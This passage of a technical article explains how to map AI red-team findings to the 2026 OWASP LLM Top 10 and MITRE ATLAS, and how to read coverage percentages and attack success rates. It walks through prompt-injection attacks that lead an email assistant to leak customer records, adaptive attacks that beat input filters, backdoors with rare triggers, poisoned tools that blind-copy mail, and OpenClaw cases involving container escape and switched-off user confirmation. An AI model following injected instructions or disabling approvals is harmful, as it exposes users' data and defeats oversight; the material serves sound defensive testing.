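Larry Maccherone, who founded the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of Excessive Agency's rise to third in the ranking, because an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own weaknesses. That is a reason not to cut agents' permissions too far, but it doesn't refute the evidence that agents with too many permissions cause harm. According to Invicti, both the vote and the incident data supported that concern.

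### Appendix A and its fixed versions

In the 2025 edition, each entry had its own links to other frameworks. OWASP has replaced these with a single crosswalk, Appendix A, which maps the ten risks to nine frameworks. Invicti lists them:

- from MITRE: ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE;
- from OWASP: the Agentic Top 10, the list of data security risks for generative AI, and the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS);
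- from NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, its companion document on generative AI;
- from the Cloud Security Alliance: the AI Controls Matrix.

OWASP ties each mapping to a stated framework version and cites that version in its list of sources. Readers can look up exactly what the contributors used, which they can't do with a table that gives no versions. Invicti says this stops the references from drifting, which is true only for the cited versions because the frameworks keep changing.

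Changes to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks, can quickly make a mapping out of date. MITRE dates version 20 to 13 October 2026, ten weeks after OWASP's document. It includes more techniques that involve AI, which even a correct mapping in Appendix A can't include. In version 19, from April, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. That change is more awkward because you can't tell from an old Defense Evasion label which of the two a finding needs.

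A mapper who uses Appendix A should copy the version along with the code and look the code up in the current release. As with any crosswalk, the mapper should also check the code against the test record.

### ATLAS's monthly releases

OWASP published the 2025 list on 18 November 2024 and its successor about twenty months later. MITRE now releases ATLAS updates monthly. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported this change in May, along with a new process for outsiders to propose techniques, mitigations and case studies.

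| Release | Main changes or size |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | First 14 agent-focused techniques and sub-techniques; 66 techniques in all |
| v5.4.0, February 2026 | Adds Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool and Escape to Host |
| 2026.05 | 101 techniques |
| 2026.07 | Includes a revised entry for AI Agent Tool Invocation |

The number of techniques grew by about half between September and May, if MITRE counted them the same way throughout. The February row comes from an unofficial reference page titled *MITRE ATLAS*, which says its version numbers come mainly from the vendor Vectra AI. The page also reports that MITRE's investigation of the OpenClaw agent that month identified seven new techniques. The version numbering style also changed, so "v5.4.0" in an older report and "2026.07" in a newer one belong to the same series.

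When ATLAS adds techniques, an old mapping usually stays valid but becomes incomplete. Before September 2025, ATLAS had no technique specifically for getting data out through an agent's tools. A tester who recorded the email attack that summer could have labelled the injection correctly but would have had no exact code for the last step, which AML.T0086 now covers.

A technique's name can change while its code stays the same. AML.T0053 was LLM Plugin Compromise until MITRE renamed it AI Agent Tool Invocation in the September update. The old name suggests the attacker has broken into a plugin. In the email attack the mail tool worked as designed, so someone mapping by the old name might have rejected a code that now clearly applies.

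A label that includes both the number and the name lets a reader recover the meaning when only one of them changes. OWASP tends to change the number, while in this case MITRE changed the name.

### Who contributes, who pays and who checks

Companies that sell protection against the listed risks help write and fund the lists. In September 2026, OWASP announced F5 and WitnessAI as new gold sponsors, and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors. In the same announcement, a Palo Alto Networks spokesman who manages Prisma AIRS, the company's AI security product, said the company was proud to contribute to the LLM Top 10.

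Zenity, the agent-security company that worked with MITRE on the 14 agent techniques, also supports OWASP's list. In the September announcement, its co-founder Michael Bargury singled out Excessive Agency and said its position on the list "tells enterprises where to start". His advice may be sound, but his company has a commercial interest in it.

The companies involved in the MITRE centre's work on ATLAS are more mixed. They include Microsoft, Siemens and Verizon Business, as well as two banks, National Australia Bank and Standard Chartered. Banks are more likely to buy AI security products than to sell them, so their interests differ from a vendor's.

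Hundreds of practitioners contribute to OWASP's list, which makes it harder for one company to steer the result. The ranking also uses incident data, so it doesn't rest on opinion alone, but that data carries only a quarter of the weight, which limits how much it can correct the vote. In ATLAS, each technique has a maturity level that shows how much evidence there is for it.

These checks fall short of independent review. OWASP's announcement describes the contributors and the incident data, but no review of the entries by people outside the project. MITRE's new process makes it easier to submit a proposal, which is not the same as having an outside expert examine it. This isn't evidence that a sponsor has altered an entry to suit its products. A buyer should be more wary when a vendor cites a rank as proof that a particular company needs its product, because the rank isn't specific to that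 company.

### Keeping a mapping current

The procedure is short, and most of the work is in the third step:

1. Write every label in full, with the edition, the code, the title and the date of the mapping. An example is "LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency, mapped 7 October 2026". For ATLAS, give the release number in place of the year.
2. When a new edition appears, list the entries whose scope has changed. Pull out the findings with those labels, and also any findings that had no label.
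3. Map these findings again from the recorded facts, without looking at the old labels.
4. Print the old and new labels side by side while customers are still using both editions.
5. Leave reports that customers already have as they are, and issue a dated revision.

Here are the results for the email finding, followed by the invented leak of tool settings:

| Fact in the record | 2025 label | 2026 label |
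|---|---|---|
| Text in a message changed what the assistant did | LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection | LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection |
| The assistant could open every record and send mail without approval | LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency |
| A customer record reached an outsider | LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| A user obtained the tool settings, but no instructions | None | LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure |

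A conversion table would have handled the first three rows correctly but missed the fourth, which had no old label to convert.

The changeover may take a while. Several testing tools and at least one university questionnaire still use the 2025 numbers. DeepStrike (2026), a security testing company, found when reviewing its guide that OWASP's main page for the list still showed the 2025 entries. A supplier can reasonably keep the labels from both editions until none of its customers' questionnaires use the old one. Totals should be based on only one edition, or the same finding will be counted twice.

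Few suppliers will want to revise every ATLAS label each month. It is probably enough to base each report on one ATLAS release, then check for new and renamed techniques when the product changes or the next report is due. An urgent new technique may justify a new test sooner.

A revised mapping also needs two dates, one for the labels and one for the test, because a new label can cover attacks that were never tested. For example, a supplier that tested the assistant with only hidden text in March 2026 can correctly move the finding to LLM01:2026 in October. But the new entry also includes instructions hidden in images, which the supplier hasn't tested.

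## What coverage percentages and attack success rates measure

Once the supplier has moved its March finding to LLM01:2026, a chart of tested categories will show prompt injection as done, although nobody has tried an instruction hidden in an image. A supplier can reduce such a chart to one number, *category coverage*, which is the share of a framework's entries for which it ran at least one test:

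category coverage = entries with at least one test ÷ all entries in the framework

Suppose one test campaign on the email assistant covers all ten entries of the OWASP LLM Top 10 and eight ATLAS techniques. Its OWASP coverage is 10 ÷ 10, or 100%. Vectra AI counts 84 techniques in ATLAS 5.1, released in November 2025, so the campaign's ATLAS coverage is 8 ÷ 84, or 9.5%. The percentages differ because OWASP has ten broad entries and ATLAS has many narrow ones, including some, such as Acquire Infrastructure, that never involve the product.

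The ATLAS coverage percentage also falls whenever MITRE adds techniques. Eight techniques would have been 12.1% of the 66 that MITRE listed in September 2025, but only 7.9% of the 101 in release 2026.05. A supplier that ran the same campaign against both releases would appear to have cut its testing by about a third.

A coverage percentage counts an OWASP entry as covered if it has at least one test, so it doesn't measure how thoroughly each entry was tested. Ten probes, one for each entry, give 100% coverage, while nine thousand probes spread evenly across nine of the ten entries give 90%. The percentage also ignores test results, so an assistant that fails every test can still have full coverage.

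Some suppliers will want to leave out entries that don't apply to their product. This is often reasonable, but the supplier decides what applies, and every entry it drops raises the percentage. If a supplier covers eight of the 84 ATLAS techniques and declares 64 of the others irrelevant, its coverage rises from about 10% to 40%.

### The evidence each OWASP entry needs

A test should count towards an entry only if it could have revealed the problem the entry describes. Sending prompts to the assistant can reveal a prompt injection, but the evidence for other entries is where prompts can't expose it. The table draws partly on OWASP's testing guide, *AI security testing*, and on Promptfoo's guide to the list.

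| Entry | What prompts can show | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Whether typed or planted text changes what the model does | Attacks through every route by which outside text gets in, such as emails, files and tool results |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Whether answers contain confidential data | Logs and tool calls, because data can leave without appearing on the screen |
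| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | Whether somebody can get the model to take a harmful action | A list of tools and permissions, and direct calls to the tools |
| LLM04:2026 Supply Chain | At best, that a new model version behaves differently | The origin of models, datasets and software parts, and scans of the model files |
| LLM05:2026 Data and Model Poisoning | Possible symptoms, such as biased or inconsistent answers | Records of where the data came from and who changed it |
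| LLM06:2026 Unbounded Consumption | Whether a cheap request produces an expensive answer | Cost measurements, spending limits and a test with many requests |
| LLM07:2026 Misinformation | Whether the model gives false answers | Questions with known answers, and a check on what a wrong answer sets off |
| LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure | Whether users can extract hidden material | A copy of that material, to compare with what the model revealed |
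| LLM09:2026 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Whether the model repeats a planted document or another customer's file | Searches of the document store under different users' accounts, without the model |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Whether the model can produce dangerous output | A test of what the receiving program does with that output |

Several entries need a test that bypasses the model. For document search, OWASP recommends querying the store directly with different users' credentials. The search fails this test if it returns documents the user has no right to see, even if the model then refuses to use them. A tester who only sent prompts would see the refusal and record a pass.

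Excessive Agency is similar. OWASP recommends sending crafted tool calls directly to the layer that controls access, because a rule that exists only in the system prompt does not reliably protect against injection. The email assistant might refuse 200 times to write to a stranger, even though its mail tool would accept the instruction from anyone who could reach it.

Promptfoo's sample test for Improper Output Handling prompts the model for a web page and checks that the answer contains no script. But the OWASP entry concerns the program that receives the answer. A pass doesn't show whether that program would run a script if it received one.

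Poisoning and supply chain attacks are the hardest to test with prompts. OWASP's *Development-time threats* places both in the environment where engineers prepare data and build models, so the tampering happens before a tester sends any prompts and may leave no visible trace. *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, a Japanese translation of OWASP's 2025 entry, describes backdoors that leave a model's behaviour unchanged until a particular trigger appears, so a tester could send ten thousand prompts without that trigger and see nothing wrong.

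Promptfoo nevertheless lists output tests under poisoning, including its plugins for harmful content, hallucination and overreliance. Its guide says the tool can't directly prevent poisoning of training data and can only help detect the effects, but a buyer who sees the supplier's report card may never read that guide.

Promptfoo gives fuller advice in *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*, which recommends keeping detailed logs of who read or changed the data and investigating the companies that provide the model and the training data. A supplier can get a result in the poisoning row without doing either.

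OWASP recommends running a fixed set of inputs with known correct outputs to detect whether poisoning has permanently altered a model's behaviour. This test works if the supplier has a reliable earlier result to compare with and the poisoning affects ordinary answers, but it would miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Promptfoo offers a scanner that looks for malicious code in model files, and its results are much closer to the evidence needed for the supply chain entry. Promptfoo also suggests running the same tests on the old and new versions of a model. If the answers change, the supplier still has to find out whether the cause was an attack, an ordinary update or a new setting.

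A prompt-only campaign can therefore support at most eight of the ten entries, some only in part. A supplier that uses another company's hosted model usually can't inspect the training data. In that case, writing "not tested, relying on the model provider's documents" under LLM05 is more useful than listing passed hallucination tests.

### Evidence from conventional security

Security vendors advertised coverage of ATT&CK, the framework ATLAS is modeled on, long before anyone asked for AI mappings. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) tested whether buyers can learn much about a product from that coverage. They studied software that monitors a company's computers for signs of an intrusion. These products rely on detection rules, and vendors tag each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it is supposed to detect.

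In October 2022, the researchers collected the rules of three commercial products: 867 from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic. They compared the rules' tags with the 191 techniques in version 11 of ATT&CK and counted a technique as covered if at least one rule carried its tag. Category coverage uses the same formula, with tests instead of rules.

| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
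|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Counting only rules the vendor rates high-risk | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

About half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage came from rules that the vendors gave a low or medium risk score, and analysts are less likely to act on those alerts. Carbon Black scores severity instead, and its coverage fell only to 46% when Virkud and colleagues kept just the high-severity rules. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while roughly a tenth of the techniques in each product had a single rule.

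The three products all left the same 53 techniques uncovered. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and found likely reasons for 51, sometimes more than one per technique. For 21, the suggested detection methods work badly, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Thirteen involve systems other than the computers the product watches, and eight take place on other companies' platforms, such as when an attacker studies the victim's social media. To reach 100% coverage, a vendor would have to write poor rules for techniques its product can't sensibly detect.

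The study's most damaging result for coverage is that products often label the same threat with different techniques. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular viruses and hacking groups, named in the rules of at least two products. For 19 of these, no two products shared any technique label. The products agreed completely on the labels for only one threat. Across all 37 threats, they agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

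Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the researchers also found nearly identical rules with different labels. Elastic and Splunk both look for suspicious use of the same Windows network utility, but Elastic files its rule under a technique for controlling a hijacked machine and Splunk under one for stealing data. Whether two products claim coverage of the same techniques therefore doesn't show whether they detect the same attacks.

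The percentages don't carry over to AI. They describe detection rules from 2022, written for ordinary computer networks, whereas a supplier's AI test report records attacks that a tester ran. Treating 50% as a normal or respectable figure for ATLAS would therefore be wrong.

The reasons behind the percentages apply to ATLAS much better than the percentages do. ATLAS techniques are also described in general terms, and an attacker can carry out each one in many ways, so testing one way is weak evidence about the others. A supplier also can't test some of these techniques on its own product. And careful people choose different ATLAS codes for the same event, as Ana and Ben did. The study can't show how often that happens with AI findings, because nobody in it labelled any.

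When the researchers showed MITRE staff the results, the staff did not defend coverage as a score. In its guidance, MITRE already warns users not to treat ATT&CK as a checklist or assume that one way of performing a technique represents all of them. One staff member argued that the inconsistent labels might even be good, because anyone evaluating a product should look at the detections in detail anyway. That is fair for an experienced analyst who has access to the rules, but a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers often chose products based on advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

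### The case for measuring coverage

Coverage is still useful because it shows testers what they haven't tested. OWASP advises testers of AI agents to set minimum coverage before they start, including which parts of the system they will test, how deeply, and with how many attacks. It also tells them to report every threat category they left out, because "coverage gaps are findings". For a product that searches documents, OWASP also treats an untested route into the document store as a finding and warns against assuming the route is safe.

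Coverage can also help with planning. In the ATT&CK study, each product covered about half the techniques, but the three together covered 138 of 191, or 72%. A security team that owned one product could see which techniques the other two claimed to add, then check whether those rules worked well. A supplier can also use coverage to plan its next round of AI tests. If the first round attacked the email assistant only through message text, the second could add attachments and calendar invitations, which are obvious candidates.

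This argument supports publishing the list of tested and untested entries. It gives much weaker support for publishing the percentage, because 90% doesn't show whether the missing entry is Excessive Agency or Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, and the first omission is far worse for an assistant that can send mail. The argument also depends on suppliers leaving untested entries empty. If a supplier fills the poisoning row with hallucination tests, the chart no longer shows the gap, and nobody plans to check where the data came from.

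Most test reports also give an attack success rate, which relates to OWASP's advice on depth. For each entry a supplier has tested, the reader needs to know how many times the supplier tried the attack and how often it worked.

### From one success rate to the next fifty attempts

The email assistant sent the customer record outside in 14 of 200 attempts, which is an attack success rate of 7%. Another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different number. A *95% confidence interval* shows how far the underlying rate could plausibly be from the measured one. Statisticians calculate it with a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. A common version, the Wilson interval, is

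(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. For 14 successes in 200, it runs from about 4% to 11%. With fewer attempts the interval is much wider. A tester who saw 6 successes in 20 would report a rate of 30%, but the interval would run from about 15% to 52%.

A low attack success rate can still mean a high risk if the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At a 7% success rate, the chance that at least one of fifty emails succeeds is 1 − 0.93^50, or about 97%.

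| Rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 34% | 87% |
| 7% | 52% | 97% |
| 11% | 69% | 99.7% |

Even at the low end of the interval, an attacker who makes fifty attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, so the uncertainty about the rate hardly matters by then. An outsider can send fifty emails in a few minutes. A buyer of this product would learn more from checking whether anything stops the attacker after the fifth email than from a more precise rate.

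A test without any successes needs the same care. Suppose a supplier reports 0 successes in 30 attempts. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, we look for the rate at which 30 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

The clean result therefore rules out a rate of 20% but not one of 9%. The email assistant, with its rate of 7%, would pass a test of 30 attempts about one time in nine. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 attempts with no successful attack. Even at a rate of 1%, an attacker with 50 tries would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

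OWASP tells agent testers to report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. It also warns against dismissing a serious outcome just because it rarely occurred in testing.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Real attempts often break both assumptions. Suppose the tester had written ten different messages and sent each one 20 times. The 14 successes could be spread evenly across the messages, or one message could have worked 14 times out of 20 while the other nine never worked. The reported rate is 7% either way, but the chance that an attacker with fifty tries gets through depends heavily on which it was:

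| How the messages behave | Attacker picks one message at random and sends it 50 times | Attacker sends each of the ten messages 5 times |
|---|---|---|
| Every message works 7% of the time | 97% | 97% |
| One works 70% of the time, nine never work | 10% | 99.8% |

The confidence interval changes as well. If one message in ten works and the rest never do, sending each one 20 times adds little information about how many such messages would work. The tester still has one success in ten, which gives an interval of about 2% to 40%. A supplier can avoid the problem by reporting the results for each message separately.

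The real chance of success can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. If a model is set to answer the same input the same way every time, the tester learns almost nothing new by repeating a message. If the mail system blocks a sender after three suspicious messages, the attacker's fiftieth email has no chance. An adaptive attacker, who changes the message after each failure, may do much better than predicted. OWASP also warns that a model that resists a single message may still give way over a long conversation.

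### When two success rates are comparable

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls the attack success rate a standard metric for evaluating the security of an AI application. A buyer with reports from two suppliers will naturally want to put the rates side by side. But the email assistant alone can produce very different rates, depending on what the supplier counts:

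| What the supplier counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Attempts in which the record reached the outside address | 14 of 200, or 7% |
| Attempts in which the assistant followed the hidden instructions | 45 of 200, or 22.5% |
| Series of ten attempts with at least one leak, if attempts are independent | About 52% |

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue that published comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support the conclusions drawn from them. They set two conditions for a valid comparison. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. They liken a breach of the first condition to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

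Two suppliers' attack success rates are comparable only if the suppliers used the same goals, attacks, number of attempts and judge (the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded). The researchers' examples from jailbreak studies show how much some of these factors can matter.

An earlier study reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one against the same Llama 2 model, but the number of attempts explains much of the difference. The new method took eight answers under each of 49 model settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring program then picked the most promising one. The established method got a single answer. If each try has a 1% chance of working, 392 tries will produce at least one success 98% of the time. The new method may still be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that.

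Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of that study with 100 harmful requests, taking 49 answers to each under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings. The chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the model more random, because some requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally, which was enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

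They also asked a Llama 2 model each of 160 requests from a different study up to 50 times, without any jailbreak, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88%. The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a good part of the jailbreak's high score could have come from the number of tries.

The goals of an attack matter because some requests labelled "harmful" aren't. The same set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Another group of ten requests was supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but the researchers found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that were plainly allowed. A model that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100% in that category, although it had clearly broken the rules only once.

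Judges make mistakes, and they can make different mistakes on different products. The rate that a judge reports is

reported rate = (real successes it recognises × true rate) + (failures it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

where the first term in each bracket is a share between 0 and 1. In the researchers' example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It still reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures fit a judge that recognises 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures, against 90% and 30% on the second. A buyer would prefer the first system, but the two are equally vulnerable.

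Changing the judge can even change which of two models looks safer. One jailbreak study that the researchers cite scored the same attack with two judges. A set of fixed rules gave a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

Reporting attack success rates gives suppliers an incentive to use less effective attacks. OWASP advises testers to tailor attacks to the product, for example by trying to misuse its email tool to leak data. A supplier that does this well will probably find more successful attacks, and so report a worse rate, than one that runs a stock collection. OWASP also advises setting aside attacks whose consequences the organisation would accept. This helps testers focus on serious problems, but it means that two companies that accept different risks will calculate their rates from different sets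 of attacks.

Even when all four conditions are the same, the difference between two rates may be due to chance. If one supplier reports 14 successful attacks in 200 (7%) and another reports 8 in 200 (4%), the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.5 to 7.5 percentage points, so the second product may be no better than the first.

A supplier doesn't need a comparable rate to show that a flaw exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests that look for examples of bad behaviour rather than measure how common it is. The 14 leaked records prove that an outsider can get customer data out of the email assistant, and the supplier has to fix that whatever its competitors report.

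## Weaknesses that a fully mapped report can miss

Suppose the supplier of the email assistant wants a quick fix for the leak and adds a filter that deletes messages with hidden instructions. The supplier then repeats the same 200 attempts, and no customer record leaks. It marks the finding as fixed and sends buyers a report. The report has a real test under every entry of the OWASP LLM Top 10 and an ATLAS code for each step, and a careful buyer could check every label without finding a mistake.

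An outsider might still steal a record through an AI assistant the week after a fully mapped report. The attacker may write a message that the assistant's filter doesn't detect, or use an attack that neither OWASP nor MITRE ATLAS lists yet. The buyer may have connected the assistant to a document store that the supplier never tested, or the software may have changed since the test. The assistant could also send a record to the wrong person even if no outsider attacks it.

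### Attacks that ignore the defence

The developers had the test messages when they wrote the filter, so the retest mainly shows that the filter recognises those messages. No successes in 200 attempts puts the underlying success rate below about 1.5%, but only for messages like those in the test set, and an attacker whose first email fails will write a different one.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the original tests of the majority had reported rates near zero. Those rates were apparently low mainly because the attacks used in the original tests were weak.

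The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the 90% isn't the chance that an ordinary criminal gets in. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing an attack would need. They also warn that the rates may not be comparable between defences. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard may be too strict for an assistant that handles restaurant bookings, but it seems about right for one that can open bank records.

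Nasr and colleagues trace the problem partly to testers reusing published prompts that worked against earlier models. Many testers also run automated attacks, but often use a general-purpose program unchanged. Such a program may rewrite its prompt after every refusal, as Dreadnode's Tree of Attacks does, even though nobody designed it to defeat the particular filter being tested. Saying that the tests used evolving attacks therefore only partly answers a buyer who asks about adaptive attackers.

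Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. It found that most of the tools that run tests put predetermined prompts through predetermined steps, and it gives garak as a typical example. These ready-made test sets are convenient and can process many prompts at once, but they may miss behaviour that develops over a long exchange. They also need a developer to add new attacks, and many no longer have an active one.

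A stock message and a message written to beat the filter both get LLM01:2026 and AML.T0051.001, so a buyer can't tell from the labels which kind the supplier used. MITRE (2026), the July release of ATLAS, does recommend adaptive testing in at least one place. It advises that a defence that cleans up the inputs of predictive models should be tested against attackers who take the cleaning into account. But that advice is in the list of mitigations, which a mapper looking for technique codes has no reason to open.

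The supplier can answer by reporting two results side by side. In this invented continuation, two testers who have read the filter's rules get three days to beat it:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, repeated after the fix | 0 leaks in 200 attempts |
| Adaptive test, by two people who knew the filter's rules | First leak on the second day, after 61 messages |

The first row is still useful because the supplier can easily repeat that test after every change. The second row is more relevant to whether the finding is fixed. If testers find nothing, the supplier should say how long they tried and what they knew, since "no leak in three days" is a much weaker claim than "secure".

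A better fix would work however the attacker worded the message. For example, the mail tool could refuse outside addresses until a person approves them. The attacker would then have to defeat the approval step, and an adaptive tester should try that too. An approval rule protects the customer only if the agent can't edit it. In its investigation of the OpenClaw agent, MITRE describes a case in which an attacker who had gained control could change the agent's settings and switch off user confirmation.

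### A different system from the one the buyer will run

Before a red team starts, somebody has to decide what it will look for. CSET calls this the *threat model*, a description of the system, its likely vulnerabilities, the people involved and the circumstances in which harm might arise. CSET compares the choice to testing a bank, where a team with lockpicks and rope will learn about the vault, while a team with personnel files will learn whether a caller can talk an employee into opening it. If the bank chooses the wrong equipment, it may come away with a false sense of security.

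Each testing tool has a built-in threat model, so the choice of tool partly determines what the test can find. A team without programmers may have to accept the threat model the tool's developers chose. CSET also suggests asking whether the target is a single model or a system with several steps. A supplier that runs a tool directly against its hosted model has not tested the email assistant's mail tool or customer lookup, even if the tool produces a report card with all ten OWASP entries.

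A test of the complete product can still differ from what the buyer will use. Suppose a bank buys the assistant and sets it up as follows:

| | In the supplier's test | At the bank | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated version | A newer version, in the bank's own cloud account | The success rate could rise or fall |
| Tools | Mailbox, customer lookup, sending email | The same, and a shared document drive | Hidden instructions can arrive by an untested route |
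| Permissions | Users can open every record the assistant can | The assistant can open every record, but each employee only some | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, now applies |
| Data | Made-up customers | Real customers with account numbers | A leak does more harm |
| Users | One person | A chat channel with forty people | One planted message could affect all of them |

Ana and Ben correctly rejected ASI03 for the test setup, but their reason no longer holds at the bank. A buyer can see this at once from the record of rejected labels, where the reason given for rejecting ASI03 is that "the user could open the same record".

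The last row has a counterpart in ATLAS's sub-technique for poisoned chat threads. MITRE describes an agent in a shared Slack channel, where one user's malicious message can influence how the agent later behaves towards everyone else. A test with one user and one conversation can't reveal this, however many messages the tester sends.

Sometimes the buyer's setup is safer than the one tested. If the bank blocks all email to outside addresses, the 14 leaks couldn't happen there. The 45 lookups still could, so the bank should check whether the assistant has another way to send data out, such as a document it can share by link. The full log lets the bank work out what risk remains, which it couldn't do if the supplier reported only "7%".

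A supplier can't test every customer's configuration, but it can reasonably test the default settings and the most permissive settings the product allows. It can also list the configuration differences that would make its results unreliable, and give buyers the test messages to try in their own setup. The bank would still need to test its own document drive, which the supplier may never have seen.

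### Changes after the test

Test results go out of date even if the buyer installs exactly what the supplier tested. The company that hosts the model may replace it, and the supplier may add a connector to another program or edit the assistant's instructions. Any of these changes can affect what the assistant does with a hidden message.

The success rate can stay the same even when different attacks succeed. Suppose the supplier sent ten messages 20 times each, and all 14 leaks came from message 3. When it repeats the test after a model update, message 3 never works, but message 8 works 14 times. The rate is still 7% and the labels are still correct, but a filter written for message 3 would now stop none of the leaks. The supplier should therefore compare the results message by message.

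An improved rate can also mislead. A new model may resist the old test messages because its developers trained it on similar ones. If a supplier never updates its test set, its results could therefore improve every year while the product stays about as easy to attack.

Some changes are deliberate attacks. In a technique that ATLAS calls AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), an attacker publishes a harmless component, waits for people to adopt it and then issues a malicious update. MITRE notes that this may get around buyers' checks, since buyers often examine a component most closely when they first consider using it. MITRE rates the technique Realized, which means real attackers have used it. Buyers who review a product's security only once, before purchase, are exposed to the same risk.

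Another entry in the July release, on tools with poisoned code (AML.T0110.001), includes an example that applies to the email assistant. An email tool sends the message the user asked for but silently blind-copies the attacker. The model follows no malicious instruction, so a tester could repeat all 200 prompts and record no injection while every email leaked. To catch this, somebody has to compare the message the assistant gave the tool with the one that left the mail server. Removing the bad version of the tool from the public download site may not help customers who have already installed it.

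A product can also change without an update. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web pages, users' commands and the output of add-ons in the same memory, with no trust levels or expiry dates. After six months of use, an agent with a memory like this has read thousands of pages, and one of them may contain an instruction that still affects it. Testers usually start with a clean installation, which would not contain that instruction.

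MITRE's entries are good evidence that attackers exploit changes made after a review, but they don't show how much an ordinary model update changes an attack's success rate. The supplier has to measure that on its own product. It can keep the model at a fixed version where the host allows this, record the version of every component, and run the fixed set of probes after each change. A new tool or a wider permission also calls for new adaptive tests, because the old probes were written for a product that could do less. The report can state when it expires, for example "valid for build 4.2 with these three tools". The contract determines whether the supplier then has to retest.

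### Attacks that had no entry yet

Frameworks record attacks after somebody has found them, so there is always a period in which a known attack has no label. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, published on 9 February 2026, shows how this works. It covers four cases from the previous two weeks:

- **25 January.** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read the credentials for connected applications and use the chat window to take control of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent ran.
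- **26 January.** Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill, an add-on for the agent. They also exploited weaknesses that made the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- **1 February.** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could lead to control of the whole computer.
- **3 February.** Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant lasting instructions in the agent, through which they could send it new commands from a remote server.

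Researchers carried out all four cases, so they are demonstrations rather than crimes. MITRE reports seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw", but also says that attackers or researchers had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere. It probably means that the seven were new to ATLAS. MITRE's table doesn't mark which ones they were.

In the current ATLAS release, MITRE dates Escape to Host, in which an attacker breaks out of a container, to 30 January 2026 and links it to an ATT&CK technique. An entry for using a victim's own agent as a remote-control channel has the same date. Modify AI Agent Configuration, another important step in the attacks, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. Judging by these dates, a mapper working in mid-January 2026 could have labelled much of each attack but would have had no exact ATLAS code for two of its most serious steps.

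An attack can be public for weeks before ATLAS lists the technique it uses. Zenity says the SesameOp backdoor inspired the technique AI Service API (AML.T0096). The malware received its commands through OpenAI's Assistants service, so they looked like ordinary AI traffic. Microsoft described it on 3 November 2025, and MITRE dates the technique to 24 December, about seven weeks later. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has since set up a faster process for analysing incidents, and that the project behind it has helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

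Claims that ATLAS neglects agents therefore need checking against a recent release. Some of the subjects that a critic might have listed a year ago now have entries:

| Subject | Entry in release 2026.07 | Date in MITRE's data |
|---|---|---|
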